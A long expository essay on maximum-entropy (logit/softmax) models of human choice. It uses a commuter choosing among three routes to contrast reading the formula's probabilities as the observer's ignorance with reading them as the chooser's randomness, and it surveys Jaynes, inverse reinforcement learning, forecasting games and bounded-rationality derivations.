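# Maximum-entropy models of human choice: the observer's ignorance or the person's randomness

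## The formula and the two claims it can make

Maximum-entropy models of choice give each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, a number representing how much the person wants that option. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, while machine learning researchers call it the softmax or Boltzmann distribution. Both groups use it to infer what people want from what they choose.

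Two fields developed separately around this task, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys them together. Dynamic discrete choice, a field of economics, estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning, its counterpart in machine learning, looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

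A record of past behaviour is often enough for prediction while conditions stay the same, but the reward matters when they change. In one example from the survey, Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that no record shows how Danes would behave under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and used the estimates to compute the car market that other tax rates would produce. For navigation, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

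Any such inference needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the "behavioural model". The simplest one is that everybody always takes the best option. Rawat and Rust point out that this model doesn't fit the data, because it allows only one choice per situation, and people in what looks like the same situation choose differently. The exponential formula avoids this problem by giving every option some probability, but it doesn't specify what that probability means. Someone who uses the formula may mean how sure they are that the person will choose an option, or how often the person chooses it.

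### A commuter with three routes

Suppose a commuter can get to work by three routes, which take 20, 30 and 40 minutes. The commuter is the chooser, the person whose choices are the data. The observer is whoever predicts those choices or tries to infer the reward behind them. Each route is an option, a, and its travel time is a feature, f(a), a measured property of the option. The observer knows the travel times and the feature average, which is the mean of a feature over the observed choices. Here the feature average is 26 minutes per trip over ten days. The observer does not know which route the commuter took on which day.

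A commuter who cared only about travel time and always took the best route would average 20 minutes. This one averages 26, and many different sets of probabilities for the three routes would give the observer that average. If the middle route has probability q, the 20-minute route must have probability 0.7 − q/2 and the 40-minute route 0.3 − q/2, and q can be anything from 0 to 0.6. The same average therefore fits a commuter who never takes the middle route and one who takes it 60% of the time and never takes the longest.

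Maximizing entropy selects one distribution from this range. Entropy is minus the sum of p log p over the options, and it measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, three equally likely routes have an entropy of 1.099, the highest possible for three options, but they average 30 minutes instead of the required 26. Among the distributions that average 26, entropy rises from 0.611 at q = 0 to a maximum of 0.975 at q = 0.292, then falls to 0.673 at q = 0.6. The distribution at q = 0.292 is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one with the highest entropy among those that match the given feature averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) justifies this choice by describing the distribution as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires".

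Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, state the general result. Whatever the features, the maximum-entropy distribution that matches their averages has the exponential form

p(a) = exp(θ·f(a)) / Z,

where θ holds one number for each feature, the fitted weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(a)) over all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For the commuter there is one feature and one weight, and the value that brings the average to 26 is θ = −0.064 per minute. Ten extra minutes multiply a route's probability by exp(−0.64), or about 0.527. The three probabilities are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154.

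To recover a reward, the observer splits the fitted weight into two factors, θ = βw. The reward weights, w, are how much the chooser cares about each feature, in a unit fixed in advance, and the reward of an option is w·f(a). The rationality parameter, β, multiplies the reward in the exponent. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the "rationality constant" because choices are uniformly random when β is zero, and the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1 as β grows. If the observer decides that a minute of travel lowers the reward by one unit, then w = −1 and β = 0.064. If a minute lowers it by a tenth of a unit, then w = −0.1 and β = 0.64. The ten days of travel determine only the product βw. Ziebart and colleagues put the reward in the exponent without a separate β, which amounts to setting β to 1.

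Their study is a large, real-world version of the commuter's problem. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Each option was a whole path from origin to destination, described by 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips not used to fit the model, its most likely path matched at least 90 percent of the driver's route 53 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a rule that always predicted the fastest route.

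The probabilities depend on what counts as an option. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good paths between two points, where one branches off at the first junction and the other two split later. If the options are whole paths, the formula gives each a probability of one third. A version that applies the exponential at every junction instead gives the early-branching path one half and the other two one quarter each. The commuter chooses among whole routes with fixed travel times, so this complication doesn't arise, and neither does the further one of actions with uncertain outcomes.

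### What the observer did not see

The observer doesn't know that the commuter chose routes by the weather. Seven of the ten days were dry and three were wet. The commuter took the 20-minute route on every dry day and the sheltered 40-minute route on every wet day. The commuter never took the 30-minute route and, under this rule, never will.

| Route | Probability from the formula | Dry days (7) | Wet days (3) | Share of all ten days |
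|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.554 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 30 minutes | 0.292 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 minutes, sheltered | 0.154 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

Seven trips of 20 minutes and three of 40 total 260 minutes, so the average is still 26 minutes. The observer's one piece of data and the arithmetic were both correct.

This commuter is a deterministic chooser, a person who always makes the same choice when every relevant circumstance is the same. Train's textbook on these models, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, starts from such choosers. Train writes the choice as y = h(x, ε), where x is the factors the researcher sees, ε is the factors the researcher does not see, and h is the process that turns them into a choice. Together, x and ε fully determine the choice. The researcher does not know ε, so the probability of a choice is the probability that ε has a value leading to it.

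In the example, x is the travel times, ε is the weather and h is the commuter's rule. An observer who knew the rule would give the middle route a probability of zero, because the rule never selects it. An observer who knew both the rule and the weather would predict every trip correctly. An observer who knows only the average has to spread the probability over all three routes.

### Two readings of 0.292

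Has the observer made a mistake? That depends on what "0.292 for the middle route" means.

On the epistemic reading, the probabilities describe the observer's information about the choice. The figure then means that someone who knows the three travel times and the 26-minute average, and assumes nothing else, should give the middle route a probability of 29.2 percent. The commuter's habits do not make this claim false, but it could be false if the average is wrong, if the observer missed a distribution with the same average and a higher entropy, or if the observer had the diary all along and ignored it. Even if the claim is true, it may not be much use, since anyone with a weather forecast and a little knowledge of the commuter will predict better.

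On the behavioural reading, the probabilities are how often the chooser would pick each option in the same situation. The formula then wrongly predicts that the commuter takes the middle route on 29 percent of days. The other two figures are also wrong. On a dry day, the commuter always takes the 20-minute route, but the formula gives it a probability of 55 percent.

The behavioural reading depends on the words "in the same situation". Suppose a second commuter follows a fixed rule for three kinds of weather, and the totals over some years happen to be 55, 29 and 15 percent. These shares would match the formula almost perfectly, but the behavioural reading would still be false of this commuter, who always makes the same choice in the same weather.

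Both readings appear in the research literature. In dynamic discrete choice, Rawat and Rust explain, people follow the best fixed rule, and entropy appears as the expected value of the parts of the reward that the person sees and the researcher does not. In inverse reinforcement learning, by their account, entropy imposes a direct preference for randomising. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) takes the second approach, assuming that the demonstrations come from a decision rule chosen to maximise reward plus entropy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise calls the exponential rule "a form of noisy optimality", which describes the person rather than the observer.

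The economists' version treats the chooser as deterministic, but it is not automatically epistemic, because it needs a distribution for the unseen factors and that distribution can be a claim about the world. If the distribution expresses what the researcher believes about the weather, the resulting probabilities describe the researcher's information. If it is supposed to be how often each kind of weather occurs, the probabilities are again predictions about how many days the commuter will spend on each route, and for this commuter they are wrong.

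A single passage often contains both readings. Shortly after the remark about commitment quoted above, Ziebart and colleagues write that under their model plans with higher rewards are "exponentially more preferred". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces the formula as the distribution that matches the averages while "making no other assumptions", and in the next sentence presents it as the probability of an agent choosing a given path. The first sentence is about what an observer should assume, but the second sounds like a fact about the agent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the two readings, listing the maximum-entropy argument and, as a separate justification, a theory in which people must spend effort to find out which option is best.

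The reading also determines what the observer can say about β and about the reward scale (the overall size of the inferred reward, as opposed to the ranking and ratios it implies). If the probabilities are frequencies, a small β means that the commuter often takes a worse route when a better one is available, but if they describe the observer's information, it may mean only that the observer has not noticed the rain. In a wetter month, the observer would infer a different θ for the same commuter following the same rule.

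| | Epistemic reading | Behavioural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "0.292 for the middle route" | An observer who knows only the travel times and the 26-minute average should give it 29.2% | In the same situation, the commuter would take it 29.2% of the time |
| What would refute it | A wrong average, a distribution with the same average and higher entropy, or relevant information that the observer had and left out | Repeated choices in the same situation with clearly different frequencies |
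| Rationality parameter, β | Not a trait of the commuter; one factor of the θ that brings the model's average to 26 | How reliably the commuter takes the better option |
| Reward scale | How sharply travel time narrows the observer's forecast | How strongly the commuter cares about a minute, provided the observer can fix β by other means |

A probability of this kind may also describe a third thing, the share of a population that chooses each option. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, pool the trips of 25 drivers to learn what they call a "collective utility function". These population shares can be accurate even if every driver follows a fixed rule.

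## Deriving the formula from what the observer does not know

The maximum-entropy principle comes from the physics of heat. A physicist predicting the behaviour of a gas may know the average energy of its particles but cannot know what each one is doing. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, treated this as a problem of inference and argued that the physicist should use the probability distribution that is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". He held that the resulting predictions are the best anyone could make from the available information, even if an experiment contradicts them.

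Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, explains the view of probability behind this. Unless it rests on frequencies, a prior probability describes "a state of knowledge, rather than anything which could be measured in an experiment". Jaynes still requires two people with the same information to assign the same probabilities, so the assignment is not a matter of taste. On this epistemic reading, the commuter's 0.292 changes when the observer learns something, even if the commuter's habits stay the same. Jaynes (1990) later called the mistake of treating one's own ignorance as a property of nature the "mind projection fallacy". An observer would commit it by concluding from the 0.292 that the commuter tosses some kind of coin every morning.

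### From the average to the exponential

The derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. The observer wants the highest possible entropy under two constraints. The probabilities must add up to one, and the average of the feature, Σ p(a) f(a), must equal the known value F, which is 26 minutes here. The method gives each constraint a multiplier and adds both constraints to the entropy:

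L = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + μ(Σ p(a) − 1) + θ(Σ p(a) f(a) − F).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each probability is zero, so for every route

−log p(a) − 1 + μ + θ f(a) = 0.

Solving for the probability gives p(a) = exp(μ − 1) · exp(θ f(a)). The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every route and must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to add up to one, so the formula is p(a) = exp(θ f(a)) / Z. This distribution is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave in the probabilities. With several features, the same steps produce one multiplier for each.

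The average determines θ. If x stands for exp(10θ), the probabilities of the three routes are proportional to 1, x and x², so the average is 26 minutes when 1.4x² + 0.4x − 0.6 = 0. The positive solution, x = 0.527, gives the θ of −0.064 per minute used earlier.

So θ is the multiplier on a constraint, and its size is the rate at which the maximum entropy changes as the required average changes. At an average of 26 minutes, raising the average increases the maximum entropy at a rate of 0.064 nats per minute, where nats are the units of entropy computed with natural logarithms. At 30 minutes, three equal probabilities already satisfy the constraint, so θ is zero. At 34 minutes, θ would be +0.064 whether the commuter enjoys long drives or has to drop off a child on the longest route. The derivation uses no assumptions about wants, effort or mistakes, which come in only when the observer decides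 to call θ·f(a) a reward.

### Counting the possible diaries

In the 1968 paper, Jaynes justifies using entropy in particular by counting the ways a set of frequencies could come about. The commuter's ten trips total 260 minutes, and only four combinations of routes have that total.

| Trips of 20 minutes | Trips of 30 minutes | Trips of 40 minutes | Possible diaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 210 |
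| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1,260 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1,260 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 120 |

The commuter's real diary is one of the 120 in the last row, out of 2,850. Most of the other diaries include some trips on the middle route. The imbalance grows quickly with the length of the record. Over a hundred days with the same average, 55, 30 and 15 trips have about 700 trillion times as many arrangements as 70, 0 and 30. Jaynes proves that, in the limit of a long record, the frequencies with the most arrangements are those of the maximum-entropy distribution.

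However, counting gives every diary equal weight, even though the weather makes some diaries more likely than others. This commuter never takes the middle route, no matter how many arrangements contain it. Jaynes therefore claims only that the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely set of frequencies to appear if the calculation includes every constraint at work in the experiment. He illustrates this condition with two observers, Mr. A and Mr. B, where Mr. B knows one more average than Mr. A. If Mr. B knew that the commuter never takes the middle route, his probabilities would be 0.7, 0 and 0.3, with an entropy of 0.611 instead of 0.975. Mr. A could still discover that he was missing a constraint, because his forecast would fail month after month.

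Jaynes thought such failures could be very valuable. Around 1900, a maximum-entropy calculation based on classical mechanics predicted more entropy than real substances had. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, one of the foundations of quantum theory.

### A forecasting game

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a different reason to maximise entropy, one that does not depend on long records. They describe a game in which a forecaster announces a probability for each outcome and is scored by the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The loss is small if the forecast gave that outcome a high probability, large if it gave a low one, and infinite if it gave zero. An opponent, whom they call Nature, picks the process that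 produces the outcomes, and may pick any process that matches the known averages. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

The proof is short. Under the maximum-entropy forecast, the loss on route a is

−log p(a) = log Z − θ f(a).

This is a linear function of the feature, so the expected loss depends only on the feature's average. For every process with average F, the expected loss is log Z − θF, which is also the entropy of the forecast. Nature therefore cannot raise the expected loss by switching from one permitted process to another. If the forecaster announced a different forecast, Nature could produce outcomes with the maximum-entropy probabilities. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities, so the different forecast's expected loss would exceed log Z − θF, making its worst case worse than that of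 the maximum-entropy forecast.

The observer's loss is 0.591 nats when the commuter makes a 20-minute trip, 1.231 for a 30-minute trip and 1.871 for a 40-minute trip. Under the weather rule, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.591 + 0.3 × 1.871 = 0.975 nats. The average would be the same if the commuter randomised according to the formula. The table compares this loss with the losses from other forecasts, for three commuters who all average 26 minutes.

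| Forecast for the 20-, 30- and 40-minute routes | Weather rule (0.7, 0, 0.3) | Choices that follow the formula (0.554, 0.292, 0.154) | Mostly the middle route (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.554, 0.292, 0.154 (maximum entropy) | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.65, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.717 | 1.125 | 1.554 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 1.458 | 1.106 | 0.735 |
| One third each | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The guarantee therefore does not depend on the commuter choosing randomly, or even on the commuter's choices having probabilities. The observer's total loss is 9.75 nats for any ten trips that add up to 260 minutes, whatever caused them. The guarantee covers only the average loss. The observer loses 0.591 nats on each dry day and 1.871 on each wet one, while someone who knew the commuter's rule and saw the weather would have no loss.

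The commuter is not an opponent, so it may not be reasonable to prepare for the worst case. In *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications* (2014), Topsøe, whose earlier work contains the log-loss result, describes Nature as a fictive person without a mind. Grünwald and Dawid also assume that Nature takes no account of the forecast. They decline to recommend the principle and warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems. The second row of the table shows how much this caution can add to the loss. An observer with a good reason to expect few middle-route trips would have had a loss of only 0.717 nats per trip for this commuter, but that observer would have known more than just the average.

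The exponential shape also depends on the choice of log loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that other ways of scoring a forecast have their own versions of entropy, with different best forecasts. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. With that score and the same 26-minute average, the safest forecast is 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. These probabilities fall in a straight line as travel time rises, whereas the formula's fall exponentially, even though nothing about the commuter has changed.

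Log loss is the natural choice in data compression, where it corresponds to the length of the code for an outcome, and in some forms of repeated gambling. It is less obviously right for predicting what a commuter will do. The counting argument gives the same exponential formula without a scoring rule, but only if the records are long and the observer gives every diary equal weight.

### Choices made in stages

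The commuter in the example picks a whole route before leaving home, but many decisions happen in stages, with new information arriving between them. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends the derivation to such decisions.

Suppose a driver can choose between a road that always takes 30 minutes and a road with a bridge. The bridge road takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed, with equal chances, and the driver finds out only on arrival. Both roads average 30 minutes. The approximate method that Ziebart and colleagues used in 2008 for uncertain outcomes takes the exponential of each complete trip and then averages over the outcomes. With θ = −0.064, the bridge road gets a weight of (1.897 + 0.527)/2 = 1.212, against 1 for the other road, so its probability is 55 percent. The extra five points come from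 the trips on which the bridge is open, even though the driver has to choose a road before knowing whether it is.

The 2010 method avoids this by maximising causal entropy, which counts the uncertainty about each action given only what the driver has seen by then. If A stands for the actions and S for the situations in which the driver takes them, it is

H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁),

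where the sum runs over the stages t. The resulting probabilities are still exponential, but the average over unknown outcomes now goes inside the exponent. Each action's exponent contains its immediate features times θ, plus the expected value of the next situation. That value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials available there, so the calculation works backwards from the last stage. Both roads now have the same exponent and a probability of one half.

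Their third theorem carries the forecasting guarantee over to this setting. The maximum causal entropy distribution P solves

min over P, max over P̃, of −Σ P̃(A,S) log P(A‖S),

where P̃ is any way of behaving that matches the feature averages, in a world whose own probabilities the forecaster knows. A fixed rule qualifies as P̃ just as well as a randomising one. They also remark that utilities in this model are "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". In statistics, a potential is a number that makes an outcome more or less probable in a model. It need not measure anything that the decision maker feels or calculates.

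Matching the averages is also useful in practice, because if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, behaviour with the same feature averages earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested this on a simulated helicopter that was supposed to hover. They added noise to a good controller to produce five imperfect flights of 100 steps each, then tried to learn a cost function from those flights. An older method looked for costs under which the flights would be optimal, but no such costs existed, and the controller it produced performed poorly. The controller built from the maximum causal entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrations. The guarantee of equal expected reward also holds for deterministic demonstrators, but the demonstrator in this experiment randomised, so the result is consistent with both readings.

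### Predicting players without a model of them

Game theorists use the exponential formula to predict the behaviour of players who do not always find their best move. They usually derive it from assumptions about the players. In *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012) instead derive it from the point of view of an outside scientist. The scientist knows each move's expected utility for a player, given what the others do, and assumes that the player reaches a certain expected utility, K. Maximising entropy under this constraint gives each move a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Because the players respond to one another, the scientist then looks for probabilities that satisfy every player's formula at once.

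Wolpert and colleagues write that this prediction "is not based on any model of human behavior" but follows from principles about how a scientist should predict. However, the value of K is itself an assumption about how well people play, even if it does not specify how they do so. Wolpert and colleagues also call a player with a larger β more rational, after deriving β as a multiplier. They mention that entropy could be interpreted as a saving in mental effort, with β reflecting how much effort computation takes. This interpretation is a theory about players, but the derivation does not depend on it.

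### Is the average something the observer knows?

The derivation treats 26 minutes as an expected value, the average of the travel times weighted by the observer's own probabilities. But the observer only has an average over ten days. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, objects that equating the two needs its own justification. There are other ways to turn data into constraints, and Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual one unsatisfactory.

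How much this matters depends on which trips the observer wants to predict. The average for the ten recorded days is known, so if someone picks one of those days at random and asks which route the commuter took, the observer's expected travel time has to be 26 minutes. The average for next month is unknown. If every day has an independent 30 percent chance of rain, a ten-day average typically differs from the long-run average by about three minutes. If the commuter's average were 29 minutes from then on, the forecast based on 26 minutes would have an expected log loss of 1.167 nats per trip, compared with 1.099 for giving each route a probability of one third. The worst-case guarantee covers only processes with the average that the observer assumed.

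In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) defends the maximum-entropy method but agrees that a sample average is not an expected value. If the observer already knows that travel time is relevant, Caticha recommends keeping the exponential form and treating θ as unknown. The observer starts with a prior, a distribution for θ before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' rule. For example, the prior might be a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 per minute. After ten days averaging 26 minutes, the most probable θ implies an expected travel time of 27.5 minutes, and after a hundred days with the same average, it implies 26.2 minutes. This calculation treats the days as independent once θ is known, so it would poorly suit an observer who suspects that wet days come in spells.

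Caticha also warns that the observer cannot determine from data alone which averages to match. Someone with the commuter's diary could compute the average of the squared travel times, which is 760, as easily as the average of the times themselves. Only one distribution matches both averages, and it gives the middle route a probability of zero. Maximising entropy cannot determine whether to match the average of the squares, so the observer needs some other basis for deciding.

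### A conflict with ordinary probability

Uffink adds that the way data become constraints is also crucial to the dispute over whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. Conditioning means ruling out whatever the evidence excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of everything else. An observer who began with all 59,049 possible ten-day diaries equally likely, and then learned that the total was 260 minutes, would be left with the 2,850 diaries in the earlier table. The middle route would then have a probability of 0.309 on a randomly chosen day, whereas maximum entropy gives 0.292. The gap shrinks as the record gets longer.

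Friedman and Shimony raised a more basic objection, which would apply even if the observer were told the expected value directly. Suppose that the observer at first knows nothing and gives each route a probability of one third, but is waiting for a report of the expected travel time. By the ordinary rules of probability, the middle route's present probability must be the average of the probabilities it could have after the report, weighted by how likely each report is. Maximum entropy gives the middle route one third after a report of exactly 30 minutes and less after any other report, such as 0.292 after a report of 26 or 34 minutes. The average can therefore be one third only if the observer is already certain that the report will say 30, which contradicts the assumption that the observer knows nothing.

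Caticha replies that the paradox confuses two kinds of ignorance. Equal probabilities are right if the observer does not know whether the expected travel time matters, but an observer who knows that it matters and does not know its value should use the exponential form with an unknown θ. An observer waiting for the report already knows that travel time matters, and so should not start from one third each. If reports of 26 and 34 minutes seem equally likely, for instance, the starting probabilities should be 0.354, 0.292 and 0.354. The contradiction then disappears, because the middle route has probability 0.292 both before and after the report. However, the observer needs some prior reason to think travel time relevant.

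Another possible reply is that an expected value is a restriction on the probabilities the observer may hold, not an event, so it makes no sense to assign it a probability in advance and average over it. This also removes the contradiction, but it makes Uffink's question harder to avoid, because observers learn about events, such as ten trips that took 260 minutes.

Some later work tries to reconcile the two methods. Davis (2015), in *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints*, derives the exponential form by Bayesian updating, without using entropy. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) treats maximum entropy as a special case of Bayesian inference in which the prior favours high-entropy distributions. If that is right, the principle is consistent with Bayes' rule, but the claim that it requires no assumptions beyond the data is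 too strong, because a preference for spread-out distributions is also an assumption.

### What counts as an outcome

An observer who spreads probability evenly must also decide what to spread it over. In the three-path example from Ziebart and colleagues, an equal split over whole paths gives them a third each. If the observer instead applies the exponential at every junction, using the value of the best way to continue, the path that branches off first gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. On the return journey the driver meets the junctions in a different order, so the percentages change although the roads are the same.

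For a forecaster who has to predict the whole path, the equal split has the lower worst-case log loss. Its loss is 1.099 nats whichever path the driver takes, while the junction-by-junction forecast has a loss of 0.693 on the early-branching path and 1.386 on each of the others. The 2010 method also works one junction at a time, but it assigns each path a probability of one third. It gives the branch with two paths a value that reflects both of them, so that branch gets two thirds of the probability at the first junction.

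Choosing whole routes does not remove the problem, because the observer still has to decide which routes are different. Suppose a new map shows two parallel streets at the start of the commuter's 20-minute route and lists them as separate routes. The options now take 20, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and the commuter's average is still 26. The maximum-entropy distribution assigns a probability of 0.584 to the two fast routes together, 0.232 to the middle route and 0.184 to the longest. The fitted weight changes from −0.064 to −0.023 per minute. An observer who used this weight to measure how much the commuter dislikes travelling would conclude that the dislike had fallen by almost two thirds, even though only the map had changed.

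Caticha uses a more general version of the principle that can correct for this. The observer starts with a distribution q(a) and maximises entropy relative to it, which gives p(a) = q(a) exp(θ f(a)) / Z. If the two fast routes share the starting weight of a single route, the observer recovers the original probabilities and θ. But the observer has to decide that they are really one route, because this doesn't follow from the average or the entropy formula. Ziebart and colleagues had to make a similar decision about their taxi drivers' routes. They counted only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which sped up the computation and excluded most routes that go round in circles.

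## Deriving the formula from how people choose

Psychologists and economists have also derived Jaynes's formula from assumptions about how a person chooses, which makes the formula a claim about people.

### Odds that ignore the rest of the menu

One such assumption comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). As Matějka and McKay state it in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, if two options both appear in two menus, the ratio of their choice probabilities must be the same in both. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the formula, the commuter takes the 20-minute route 1.897 times as often as the 30-minute one. If the 40-minute road closes, that ratio has to stay the same, so the probabilities become 0.655 and 0.345.

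Luce's condition implies a ratio rule. Let v(a) be the probability of choosing route a when all the routes are open. If some routes are closed, the probabilities of the rest must keep the same ratios and add up to one, so each must be v(a) divided by the sum of v over the remaining routes. Every positive number is the exponential of some number, so we could write v(a) as exp(u(a)), but this only changes the notation. For example, a commuter who chose routes in proportion to one over their travel time would satisfy Luce's condition with probabilities of 0.462, 0.308 and 0.231, which do not fall exponentially as travel time increases.

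To get the exponential, one has to add that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the short proof. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an option whose reward is higher by d. The odds of the first route over the third equal the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third, so

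ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If better options are always more likely, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with a positive β. For the commuter, a ten-minute difference multiplies the odds by 1.897, and a twenty-minute difference multiplies them by 1.897², or 3.6, the ratio of 0.554 to 0.154. The proof needs at least three options, because with only two there is no chain of odds to multiply. Other rules then fit equally well, such as one in which the probability follows a bell curve.

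The commuter who chooses in proportion to one over travel time breaks the second assumption. The odds of choosing a 20-minute trip over a 30-minute one are 1.5, but the odds of choosing a 30-minute trip over a 40-minute one are 1.33, although both gaps are ten minutes. However, if this commuter's reward falls with the logarithm of travel time instead of the time itself, the same choices fit the exponential formula exactly, with β = 1. Someone's choices can therefore conflict with the formula only if the observer has some independent idea of the reward.

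### Entropy as part of the chooser's problem

Other derivations give the chooser a problem to solve. Suppose the commuter picks the probabilities that maximise

Σ p(a) r(a) + H(p)/β,

where r(a) = w·f(a) is the reward and H(p) is the entropy of the commuter's own choices. The same steps as in Jaynes's derivation make p(a) proportional to exp(β r(a)). Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that the same distribution maximises entropy for a given expected utility and maximises expected utility for a given entropy. They treat the first as a principle of estimation for an observer and the second as a principle of decision for somebody with limited resources.

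The second version is surprising as a description of the commuter. If each minute of travel lowers the reward by one unit, β is 0.064 and one nat of entropy is worth 15.6 minutes. A commuter who always took the fastest route would have a 20-minute trip and no entropy. A commuter who follows the formula has a 26-minute trip and 0.975 nats of entropy, worth 15.2 minutes. The second commuter gives up six minutes a trip for something worth more than twice as much, and the theories differ on what that something is.

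Ortega and Braun treat it as effort that the commuter avoids. The chooser starts with prior choice probabilities, p₀, which one can think of as habits, and pays to move away from them. The quantity to maximise is then

Σ p(a) r(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

If the three habits are equally strong, the effort of reaching the formula's probabilities is equivalent to 1.9 minutes of travel, which brings the commuter's total for travel and effort to 27.9 minutes. With no effort, the total would be 30 minutes. Making certain to take the fastest route would raise it to 37.2 minutes, because the effort would be equivalent to 17.2 minutes.

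Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three conditions on the effort needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. The effort must depend only on how probable the narrower set is given the wider one, add up when the narrowing happens in steps, and be higher for less probable sets. Every halving of the possibilities then takes the same effort, (ln 2)/β. Their physical model is a gas molecule in a box, where the work needed to push the molecule into a smaller part of the box follows the same logarithm. They allow the conversion rate between information and effort to differ for other devices. The physics does not establish whether a commuter's mental effort adds up in this way, which is a question for psychology.

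The solution also depends on the person's starting habits, p₀. The probability p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) exp(β r(a)), which reduces to the usual formula only if p₀ is the same for every option. A commuter with habitual probabilities of 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154 and a β of zero would choose as the usual formula predicts without caring about travel time.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives the same probabilities from a simple search, so the chooser doesn't have to calculate any of this. Routes come to the commuter's mind at random, and the commuter accepts each one with a probability that depends on its reward. Suppose the probability is 1 for the 20-minute route, 0.527 for the 30-minute route and 0.278 for the 40-minute route. If every draw is from all three routes, including any already rejected, the commuter chooses them with the formula's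 probabilities after considering 1.66 routes on average. Ortega and colleagues say that someone who runs out of time in this way only appears, to an outside observer, to be trading reward against the effort of thinking. They prefer this account because a person who really weighed that effort would have to think about the weighing too, and so on without end.

### Paying to find out which route is best

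Matějka and McKay start with a chooser who doesn't know how good the options are. Before choosing, the person can ask any questions about any of the options. The model subtracts from the person's expected payoff λ times the expected fall in the entropy of their beliefs, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions. The person then takes whichever option looks best. Choices still vary when the true payoffs stay the same, because a limited investigation sometimes gives the wrong answer.

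The best strategy gives each option a probability proportional to P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/λ), where v(a) is its true payoff and P⁰(a) is its average probability across all the situations the person might be in. This becomes the usual formula, with β = 1/λ, if the options look alike before the person investigates. The routes could look alike to our commuter if the three travel times changed places among them every morning. If the same road is always the fastest and the commuter knows it, there is nothing to investigate, and the theory predicts the 20-minute route every day.

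The size of λ is another reason for doubt. To produce a 26-minute average with shuffled travel times, getting the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers would have to be as much trouble for the commuter as 10.8 minutes of driving. Looking at a traffic report is surely less trouble than that. Scarce attention may well explain some choices among jobs or insurance policies, but it explains this one poorly.

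Even where attention is the right explanation, it produces the exponential only when information is measured in a particular way. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) attribute the formula to the Shannon entropy cost that Matějka and McKay use, and show that rational inattention can also lead to other choice formulas.

### A taste for variety, or the cost of being careful

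Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a broader class of choosers. Each picks the probabilities that maximise

Σ [u(a) p(a) − c(p(a))],

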